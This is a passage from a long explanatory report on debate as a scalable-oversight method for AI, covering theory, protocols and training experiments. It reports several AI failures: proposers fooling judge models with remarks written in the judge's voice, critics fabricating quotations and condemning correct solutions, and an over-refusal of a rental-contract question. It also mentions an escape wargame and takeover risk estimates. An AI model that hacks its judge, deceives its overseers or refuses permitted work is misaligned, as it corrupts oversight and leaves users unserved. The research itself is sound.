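The case from the OpenAI work rests on examples that a small group built for a few physics puzzles. The examples show that people can make obfuscated arguments, but not how often a liar would win with one. Barnes and Christiano call obfuscation a possible "quantitative limitation" and note that it is less clearly useful to a liar in free-text debates, where a liar has many other tactics. They also suggest looking for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, as a way around the problem.

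Language models could shift the balance toward either the honest or the dishonest debater. A model can write 100 plausible steps in seconds, which no human debater can do, but an opposing model can also read them in seconds. As models get better at checking, a dishonest debater needs a longer or subtler argument to hide a mistake, but doubters claim that a stronger debater can produce one. No experiment has settled which side gains more.

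Later experiments have done little to answer the question. Irving has written that follow-up studies of scalable oversight, with or without debate, were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. A study can find that debate beats consultancy by several points on short questions without giving a dishonest debater enough room to build an obfuscated argument. That result would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence against Barnes and Christiano.

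### Irving's doubts in 2026

Irving, who still works on scalable oversight, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the difficulty is that a model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at producing the counterevidence that ought to defeat it. Because training rewards winning, it can push the model towards such claims.

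In his view this threatens every method of scalable oversight, including iterated amplification, where a model's answers to many small questions add up to supervision on a large one, and constitutional AI, where a model supervises training by applying written principles. He said there was "a pretty good shot" of hitting the problem once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise.

Today's experiments may be too early to show whether complex tasks defeat debate. Irving said that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. This makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. Debate may work over three rounds but fail over fifty, and current failures may occur only because the models can't keep track of the argument.

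Irving also said that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." The theorems on debate assume that a claim splits into parts a person can judge, so they don't contradict him. He was thinking of a model whose ability comes from many heuristics that nobody has spelled out, and he said nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work on such a model.

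### Why success with weaker systems may not carry over

Irving gives the example of the board game Go. A Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent, a form of reward hacking, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving saw the same thing in his own play as a 1-dan amateur (a strong club player), when he played too many games against much weaker people and began to pick up their bad moves.

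Debate avoids part of this because in self-play the opponent improves along with the player, but the judge doesn't improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could correct for their judge's bias toward long criticisms because they could see it. The worry is that with systems beyond human level, nobody would see the judge's weakness.

Irving expects something like a phase shift when training moves from systems that people can supervise to systems they can't, and all the evidence so far comes from the first kind. He gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on poetry as well, it still avoided such remarks in factual answers but would write racist poems.

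Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better ones should carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving agreed that they might, but said developers shouldn't count on it as much as they do. He cited a current Claude model that had refused to help with a question about his rental contract, as if it were a cyberattack. One such mistake is weak evidence of how systems beyond human level will behave. His stronger point is that developers can't check whether good behaviour generalises across a gap when all their data comes from one side of it.

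The disagreement is almost as old as AI debate. In 2018 or 2019, Dario Amodei, the third author of the 2018 paper and now chief executive of Anthropic, held that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving, who recalled sketching the two positions on blackboards at OpenAI, doesn't claim to know that Amodei is wrong. He said that a model that helps to supervise its own training might move closer to good behaviour if it starts close enough, but that reward hacking could reinforce itself if it starts too far away. He also said that some training methods may have no good end point wherever they start.

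### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI more capable than people could be catastrophic, is more pessimistic. He and Irving argued for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange that November in *Transcript*. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the other signalled how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

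Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better debate protocol would not be enough to refute it, because somebody would still have to adopt the protocol and pay for it. Irving had told 80,000 Hours in June that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that laboratories in an all-out race would find it hard to accept this. But he thought that even slight pressure from governments to coordinate could be enough to change that. He estimated that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it.

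Christiano also thinks that developers may have to slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a lecture published with the interviewer Rob Wiblin, he called current fixes for AI systems that come into conflict with their developers "promising but partial". He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can, and hoped it would be much lower if they did not.

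## The case for debate as a practical training method

Developers already train models on other models' judgments because many of the tasks they care about have no answer key. Debate is worth using on those tasks if it gives a more accurate reward than the other methods a developer could afford, even without a theorem guaranteeing that it works.

In a post about their experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues argue that nearly every task has some part that a program can't check. For example, a coding agent can write code that passes all its tests but that nobody can maintain. People could judge that, but one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training needs a great many attempts. So the team expects developers to have the current generation of models judge the next one, while people write the debate rules, audit the results and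 revise the rules.

They also suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. An agent that earns rewards by tampering with its tests may learn that any means are acceptable and apply that lesson to other tasks. As a safeguard, they propose a critic that improves along with the proposer.

After training, users see only the proposer's first answer, so it doesn't matter if the critic lies. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. For the proposer's answers to improve, good answers must beat bad ones more reliably than they would without a critic. This is a much weaker condition than the theorists' requirement that honesty be a winning strategy. But obfuscated arguments are still a problem, because a proposer that learned to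 hide mistakes where no critic could find them would win in training, and users would then get its flawed answers.

### Competition maths with a weaker judge

The main evidence is DeepMind's experiment with debates over competition maths. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, as a developer's new model would overtake the older model supervising it.

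The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team trained on half of them and tested on the rest. The judge only had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was right. In each training batch, the model learned to propose from about half the examples and to criticise from the rest.

The team compared debate with rewards from the same judge without a critic and with rewards based on the real answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

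| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Real answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the real answers. The gain is small, about one more correct answer in every 47 problems. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but they say this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the judge-only figure pools three, and the figure for the real answers comes from a single run.

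The difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy rose and then fell as training went on, while with debate it levelled off near its highest point. The researchers could find the peak because they had the answers, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop and could easily train past it.

To track reward hacking, the team used a correlation coefficient that compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they are unrelated. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 and it gives the proposer no reason to improve. The coefficient fell steadily during training with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

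The transcripts show how the proposer fooled the judge. Without a critic, it learned to add remarks to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer in the debate runs didn't learn to add such remarks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

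Debate took longer to reach its peak. The team had to cut the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) to a quarter of its value to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. They also tested proposers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. The proposer improved until roughly 40% of the way through training and the critic until roughly 25%, with no clear gains after that. They saw no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018.

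Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one. The proposer hacked this reward faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer wrote its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format took effort away from the maths. This result suggests that small steps alone may not be enough to help a judge, although no critic was there to point out the bad step.

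The team also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, and sometimes it revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Training still raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than arguing for a false answer. As the team concedes, this is a mild test, because a model told to mislead is easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

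### A judge that can't solve the problem

A board reading the hospital plan couldn't have written it. The DeepMind experiments come closest to this situation in a version with a weakened judge. The team switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own.

In this version, the judge's verdicts were most stable when the proposer could answer the critic, less stable with a critic alone, and least stable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the extra round, the weak judge nearly matched the accuracy the standard judge achieved with one round of criticism. The standard judge gained nothing from the extra round because a single criticism already kept its verdicts stable.

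In debates before the weak judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates than in the short ones. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of more rounds.

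### Critics that object to everything

In the early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limits applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

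Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain it. But their 150-word limit may leave the critic unable to explain a subtle mistake. In the hospital plan, a critic can point out the bed shortage in one sentence, but would need much more space to explain that the staffing and discharge chapters rely on the same optimistic estimate of winter illness, and why that estimate is wrong. The limit favours faults that are quick to state, which may not be the most serious ones in a complex task.

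The critic ended up objecting to almost every solution, even when its instructions told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct ones. The same happened when it was told to make the strongest case against every solution, because in both versions its reward was the share of votes against the proposer. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections were to steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

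A further test suggests that the critic's main difficulty was persuading the judge. The team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the real answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. If this holds more widely, a critic may be able to identify what is wrong with a plan but unable to convince the judge.

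Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, training with either form of debate led to accuracy between that from training with the judge alone and that from training with the real answers, as the team had hoped. But in the longer form, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then declared the solution wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

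The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct work. This is possible because training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average. Suppose the judge accepts one correct solution in ten and one wrong solution in fifty. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones. That difference could become too small to learn from, and the results published so far don't show how close these runs came to that point.

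Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, so it had little left to learn. They believe this is why the other team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind problems were harder and left room for improvement in both solving and criticising. The experiments also gave critics different advantages. Critics in the Qwen runs could write several times as much as the longest DeepMind limit allowed, and they spoke last in the longer debates, whereas the proposer spoke last in DeepMind's.

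Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's own runs without word limits, which suggests that the limits explain a good part of the difference. The Qwen runs used a single random seed, so their results might differ if repeated. But both teams found that a critic rewarded only for winning learns to attack correct work. Possible fixes include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. It is unclear whether such rules would eliminate the problem or only cause it to appear in another form.

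Matching the rewards to a theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that theorists designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The tasks required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully aligned the rewards with the theory's assumptions, but they still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

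### Whether the critic needs training

If a fixed critic works as well as one that trains alongside the proposer, developers could drop the most unstable part of the method. An early training experiment had already raised doubts about how much the exchange between debaters matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater defended an assigned answer, so the experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not whether the model's own answers improved.

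After the debaters were trained, judges were right 4 percentage points more often. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge did not bring a similar gain. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words as before, while the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. GPT-4o, a different judge, largely agreed with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive, but agreed much less about which consultants were. This suggests that the debaters learned to argue better in general, while the consultants learned what worked on one judge.

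Refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate, but it was also right 75% of the time when it read the cases of two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Debates in which each debater had one turn, with no chance to reply, worked as well as those with two turns each. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the evidence for both sides.

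Arcadia Alignment, a group studying debate as a training method, investigated the question in 2026 with a cheaper experiment. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, for about $500 per question. A weaker open model then judged the results. The researchers imitated training with best-of-n rather than actually training the debaters. This procedure draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

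If the judge ranks N solutions from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n picks the one at rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10, so a larger n imitates stronger training. The researchers could apply the same method to the critic by favouring the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence, and they could strengthen either side without changing the other.

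They tried this on 28 questions covering programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On programming, selecting the solutions the judge liked most made the proposer less accurate, a small example of reward hacking. Adding a critic stopped the decline, even when the researchers picked its critiques at random. Selecting the critic's strongest critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters either, also found that one critique gave most of the benefit. This held only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

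In DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen critic, by contrast, debate did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The most likely explanation is that training and best-of-n put different kinds of pressure on the proposer. Best-of-n can only select from what the model already writes, so it finds a trick only if the model occasionally uses it. Training can turn a rare trick into a habit, as it did with the remarks in the judge's voice. A fixed critic that can handle an occasional trick may fail when the proposer uses it regularly.

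This remains a guess. Arcadia's researchers say that their method can't detect small benefits from a stronger critic, and that harder questions might reveal them. Their debaters also couldn't reason privately before speaking, so a critic would often raise several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting it. Settling the question would require training the same proposer several times, with a frozen critic in some runs and a learning critic in others, on tasks where the judge alone fails.

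### How other methods compare

Debate also competes with other ways for a weak system to supervise a strong one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compares four games in which an overseer faces a more capable opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is defending the right answer. In Mafia, players try to work out which of them is secretly eliminating the others. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden malicious function in a program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another tries to stop it.

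The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They took each model's general rating from a public chatbot ranking, rated the model separately at each game, and fitted lines showing how skill at the game grew with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger.

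| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent lead is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, while an overseer acting at random almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore hardly better than guessing. The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. They assume the fitted lines continue in the same direction.

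These estimates already assume the best arrangement of overseers. A trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on. This works only if every step succeeds, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also found that a more capable judge did better at Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge, since they argued against opponents of equal skill. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more than overseers from greater ability. If the pattern in Debate lasted, a developer could keep debate working by improving the judge. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to play the games, and the experiments with trained critics suggest that debaters find ways to exploit a judge once training rewards them for it.

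### What one checkable answer can't show

Almost all of the training evidence comes from tasks with a known answer. A correct maths solution contains no error that changes the answer, so a careful judge can check any objection that claims to have found one and dismiss it as false. But every hospital plan has real weaknesses, such as a clinic that is too far away or a budget line that is too tight, so a critic could object to everything and rarely have to lie. The judge would have to decide whether the weakness is serious enough to reject the plan, and the maths experiments don't train or test that judgement.

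Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to resist on such tasks, since an LLM judge can't test a plausible argument against an objective answer. It would also be harder to detect, because their coefficient compares verdicts with the truth, and no one has an answer key for a plan. They suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth while smaller models debate. That would show whether the small judge is diverging from the larger model, but not whether both approve the same bad plans.

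In one respect, the maths tests were harder to judge than a plan would be. The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right number. After finding a flaw, the judge therefore still had to work out the answer itself. On a plan, a fatal flaw such as the bed shortage would be enough for a verdict.

Hacking may also spread more easily than skill. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the mathematical ability learned from real answers carried over poorly to new problems, but the ability to convince the judge carried over much better. This may be because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Mixing a few easily hacked tasks into training could therefore damage the model's behaviour on many others. That damage would most likely come from tasks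 like the hospital plan, where a judge is easiest to fool.

Little direct evidence exists on whether debate works for complex, multi-dimensional tasks. Researchers who used debate to audit research reported in November 2026 that it gave little or no gain over a lone judge.

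## Can interacting requirements be split into parts that a judge can check?

The maths experiments don't show whether debaters can split a plan with many requirements into parts and argue about one part at a time. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole case, which may be too long to write. In recursive debate, she splits a claim, then splits one of its parts, and so on, but this is vulnerable to obfuscation. Two newer protocols are designed to prevent obfuscation while still splitting claims. Both work well only if a few wrong parts can't easily change the overall conclusion, which may not be true of the hospital plan's twelve requirements.

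### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

In the older recursive debates, Bob had to name the false part of Alice's case. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the topic of the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the remaining sub-claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses in proportion to it if she didn't.

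Suppose Alice claims that a plan meets all twelve requirements, but one of them fails and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the plan has no chance of passing and that each requirement has an 11 in 12 chance of being met. These estimates are consistent because he is sure that exactly one requirement fails but doesn't know which one. Alice can only pick a requirement and say that he rated it too low. If the judge then checks it, she gains 1/12 of a point eleven times in twelve and loses 11/12 of a point the other time, so on average she no longer profits from the hidden flaw.

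Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing someone else's code. Reviewers often can't find the bug, but they can tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there. Alice therefore has to supply enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Why fragile arguments lose

Now suppose that the plan meets all twelve requirements and Bob lies, using the same estimates as before. He loses only 1/12 of a point to Alice, because he was nearly right about every requirement. That deters him only if he would lose less by being honest. The rules give Alice a small reward when Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer, and raise the stakes in every round by a factor ρ, which the designers choose. With one split and ρ set to 2, Bob would lose 1/4 of a point by honestly agreeing with her, so he does better by lying. If ρ is 12,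 he would lose only 1/144 of a point, and honesty is the better choice.

Bob couldn't rely on such small doubts about each requirement if any seven of the twelve were enough. To claim that the plan fails when it meets all twelve, he would have to allege at least six failures. His estimates would then be off by a half on average, and he would lose more than he would by being honest, even with ρ set to 2.

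Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The smallest such ρ is the decomposition's sensitivity. In their example, two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4.

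An honest Alice needs a stable argument, because Bob can defeat a true argument that is too fragile, and the debate then rejects a good plan. Fragility doesn't help a dishonest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the debate may reject some good plans because neither the judge nor Bob can tell a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over many questions. With a tolerance ε of 1%, Alice can be wrong on up to 5% of them, and those could be the important ones. The theorem also requires that, for nearly every question, Alice could correctly answer every sub-claim of a stable decomposition. With three splits and the same tolerance, the theorem allows her to fail this requirement on about one question in 1,600 when ρ is 2, and on about one in two million when ρ is 12.

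The guarantee also rests on a weak kind of equilibrium, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. The proof builds Bob's reply step by step, but each step requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run the construction. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't show that training will find him. The limit on his size also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, because it contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about 69 billion for twelve.

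The 2025 version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected it. The new definition limits how often each sub-claim is wrong overall, while the old one used probabilities that depended on the earlier sub-claims.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account that predates the correction, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on it, Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI experiments, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought it didn't solve her original examples and excluded any argument that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments if the designers set ρ high enough, but the debate then takes about as much work as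 checking every step. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence.

The one attempt to train the protocol gives little evidence on this question. Guan and Hou used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the prover's sub-claims often drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. In one sample debate, the estimator put every sub-claim near 50%, although it could read the passage. But they planned to update the prover only once every five training rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds, and it hardly changed. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test for obfuscation. Both protocols assume a sensible split, and the result shows that small models can fail to write one.

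### The 2026 protocol, move by move

Li and colleagues, three of whom had corrected the earlier theorem, found a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems. It has five moves:

1. Alice answers the question, for example by saying that the plan is acceptable.
2. She splits her answer into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand combines these into an overall answer. If that differs from the answer she gave, she loses.
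3. Bob calculates how sensitive the overall answer is to errors in hers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend what she said about it, and the debaters return to move 2.
5. After d splits, the judge checks the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if she was right about it.

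Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob can pick one at random, without reading any, and find an error at least a quarter of the time. If she had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn her claim, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. So the rules let him object to how she split the claim, and Alice then has to find an argument that would still hold if she were wrong about more of the parts.

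Bob only needs to know how the sub-claims combine, not which ones are false. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training, though they haven't trained any models on it.

### Calculating sensitivity

The quantity Bob calculates is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from research on how many questions an algorithm has to ask to reach an answer. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the overall answer if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B), and the sensitivity is the largest total weight he can give out within a limit for each sub-claim:

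ρ = maximum of Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,

where w(B) ≥ 0, and for every sub-claim i the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

ρ measures how thinly errors can spread across sub-claims and still make the overall answer wrong. If ρ is 12, the overall answer can be wrong every time even though each sub-claim is wrong only one time in twelve, because the errors can fall on a different sub-claim in each case. If ρ is 2, the overall answer can be wrong every time only if some sub-claim is wrong at least half the time.

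The same number comes out of a second calculation, which puts weights t(i) on the sub-claims instead:

ρ = minimum of Σ t(i) over all sub-claims i,

where t(i) ≥ 0, and for every sensitive block B the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ. If Alice's overall answer is wrong, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the answer. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer to that sub-claim, so the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, the judge sees a false answer with probability at least ρ^-d.

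An honest Alice who can find a decomposition within the limit never loses, so a single loss means her claim is false. The debaters can therefore repeat the debate until they are confident.

### The hospital plan in numbers

If the plan has to meet all twelve requirements, each requirement is a sensitive block by itself. Each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 12.

Suppose instead that meeting any seven requirements is enough, and Alice claims that the plan meets m of them. Her verdict is wrong only if at least m − 6 of these claims are wrong, so each claim gets a weight of 1/(m − 6) and ρ is m/(m − 6). The sensitivity is lower when she can honestly claim more requirements.

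Under a third rule, the verdict depends on whether the number of met requirements is odd or even. The rule is artificial, but it is an extreme case of interaction because every requirement changes what all the others imply. Any single error reverses the verdict, so ρ is 12 again.

The table assumes three splits with the same rule each time.

| Rule | Alice's claim | ρ | ρ³ | Debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim |
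|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must pass | 12 pass | 12 | 1,728 | about 5,180 |
| Any 7 are enough | 12 pass | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| Any 7 are enough | 9 pass | 3 | 27 | 80 |
| Any 7 are enough | 7 pass | 7 | 343 | about 1,030 |
| Odd or even number decides | any number pass | 12 | 1,728 | about 5,180 |

Three rounds of splitting into twelve parts produce 1,728 final sub-claims, so a sensitivity of 12 gives no advantage over checking them all. A current model could write out that many sub-claims, so doubly-efficient debate would be enough. Sensitivity matters more for larger trees. Six rounds produce almost three million final sub-claims, but ρ^6 is only 64 when the sensitivity ρ is 2.

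When every requirement must pass, rejecting a plan takes much less work than approving it. If Alice argues that the plan fails because of one requirement, she can be wrong overall only if she is wrong about that requirement. The sensitivity is then 1, and Bob always picks that requirement. This is the critic's advantage in ordinary debate, and it depends on somebody knowing which requirement fails.

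These calculations also assume that the judge always rules correctly. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice has about a 21% chance of losing at least one of 23 debates. The debaters can still tell her from a liar, who loses at least one debate in eight. But at a sensitivity of 12, a liar may lose only one debate in 1,728 to a perfect judge, and a 1% error rate would hide the difference. Fuzzy human judgement is therefore a much bigger problem for fragile decompositions than for stable ones.

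### Faults that belong to no single requirement

Li and colleagues require that if Alice answers every sub-claim correctly, the agreed rule gives the right overall answer. The hospital example breaks this condition if the twelve sub-claims are that each chapter is sound. Three sound chapters together need more beds than the hospital has, so all twelve sub-claims are true and the verdict is still wrong. Bob would never find a false sub-claim, and his sensitivity calculation would not reveal the problem.

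The fault needs its own sub-claim, such as "the chapters together need no more than 40 beds." Adding it raises ρ from 12 to 13. Adding a sub-claim for every pair and triple of chapters instead brings the total to 298, all of which must hold, so ρ is 298. Alice could combine them into one sub-claim that no chapters conflict, but the next split would have to break that into up to 4,083 combinations of two or more chapters, so the large number of sub-claims would only move down a level.

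Checking shared resources takes fewer sub-claims. Five more, about beds, nurses, money, scanners and ambulances, would bring the total to 17, and each would compare demand from all twelve chapters at once. But these checks would miss a problem such as a patient at an outlying clinic needing a same-day scan when the plan has enough scanners but puts them in the wrong town. Catching that would require adding sub-claims about common patient journeys, and there is no general method for knowing when such a list is complete.

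The rules also don't say who should propose the missing sub-claim. Alice writes the split and has no reason to include a sub-claim that would defeat her plan. Bob can only object to the sensitivity or pick from her list. Li and colleagues leave the matter to the agreed rule, which may reject a split if people can't easily verify that it covers the whole claim. That would work if the health board noticed that nobody had counted the beds, but debate is meant to help a board that would miss the omission.

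One remedy is to let Bob add sub-claims, such as the bed shortage if he has found it. But this isn't part of the proof, and it requires Bob to find the fault himself, which the protocol was designed to avoid. If neither debater can find a harmful combination, the obfuscation problem returns, in the list of sub-claims rather than in Alice's answers to them.

Language models already write decompositions like these for other purposes. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge whether an AI agent had completed its task by splitting that claim into sub-claims that must all hold. In its bug-fix example, the sub-claims are that the agent has fixed the bug and that it has introduced no new defects. The second is the hardest to check because it is a catch-all, covering every interaction between the fix and the rest of the program. On the hospital plan,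 a catch-all such as "the chapters work together" would also make the list complete, but it would leave the judge with nearly the whole original problem.

Splitting helps when the fault lies inside one part. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested an automatic checker on scientific claims, and the checker's most common failure was approving a claim with several true parts and one false one. For example, two claims listed the same two effects of a gene variant on nerve cells, but one said the variant then causes the loss of some of those cells and the other said it delays the loss. The checker approved both claims when it read them whole, but rejected the false one after splitting them. Splitting doesn't expose a conflict between chapters in this way, because neither chapter is false on its own.

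### Why another protocol wouldn't do much better

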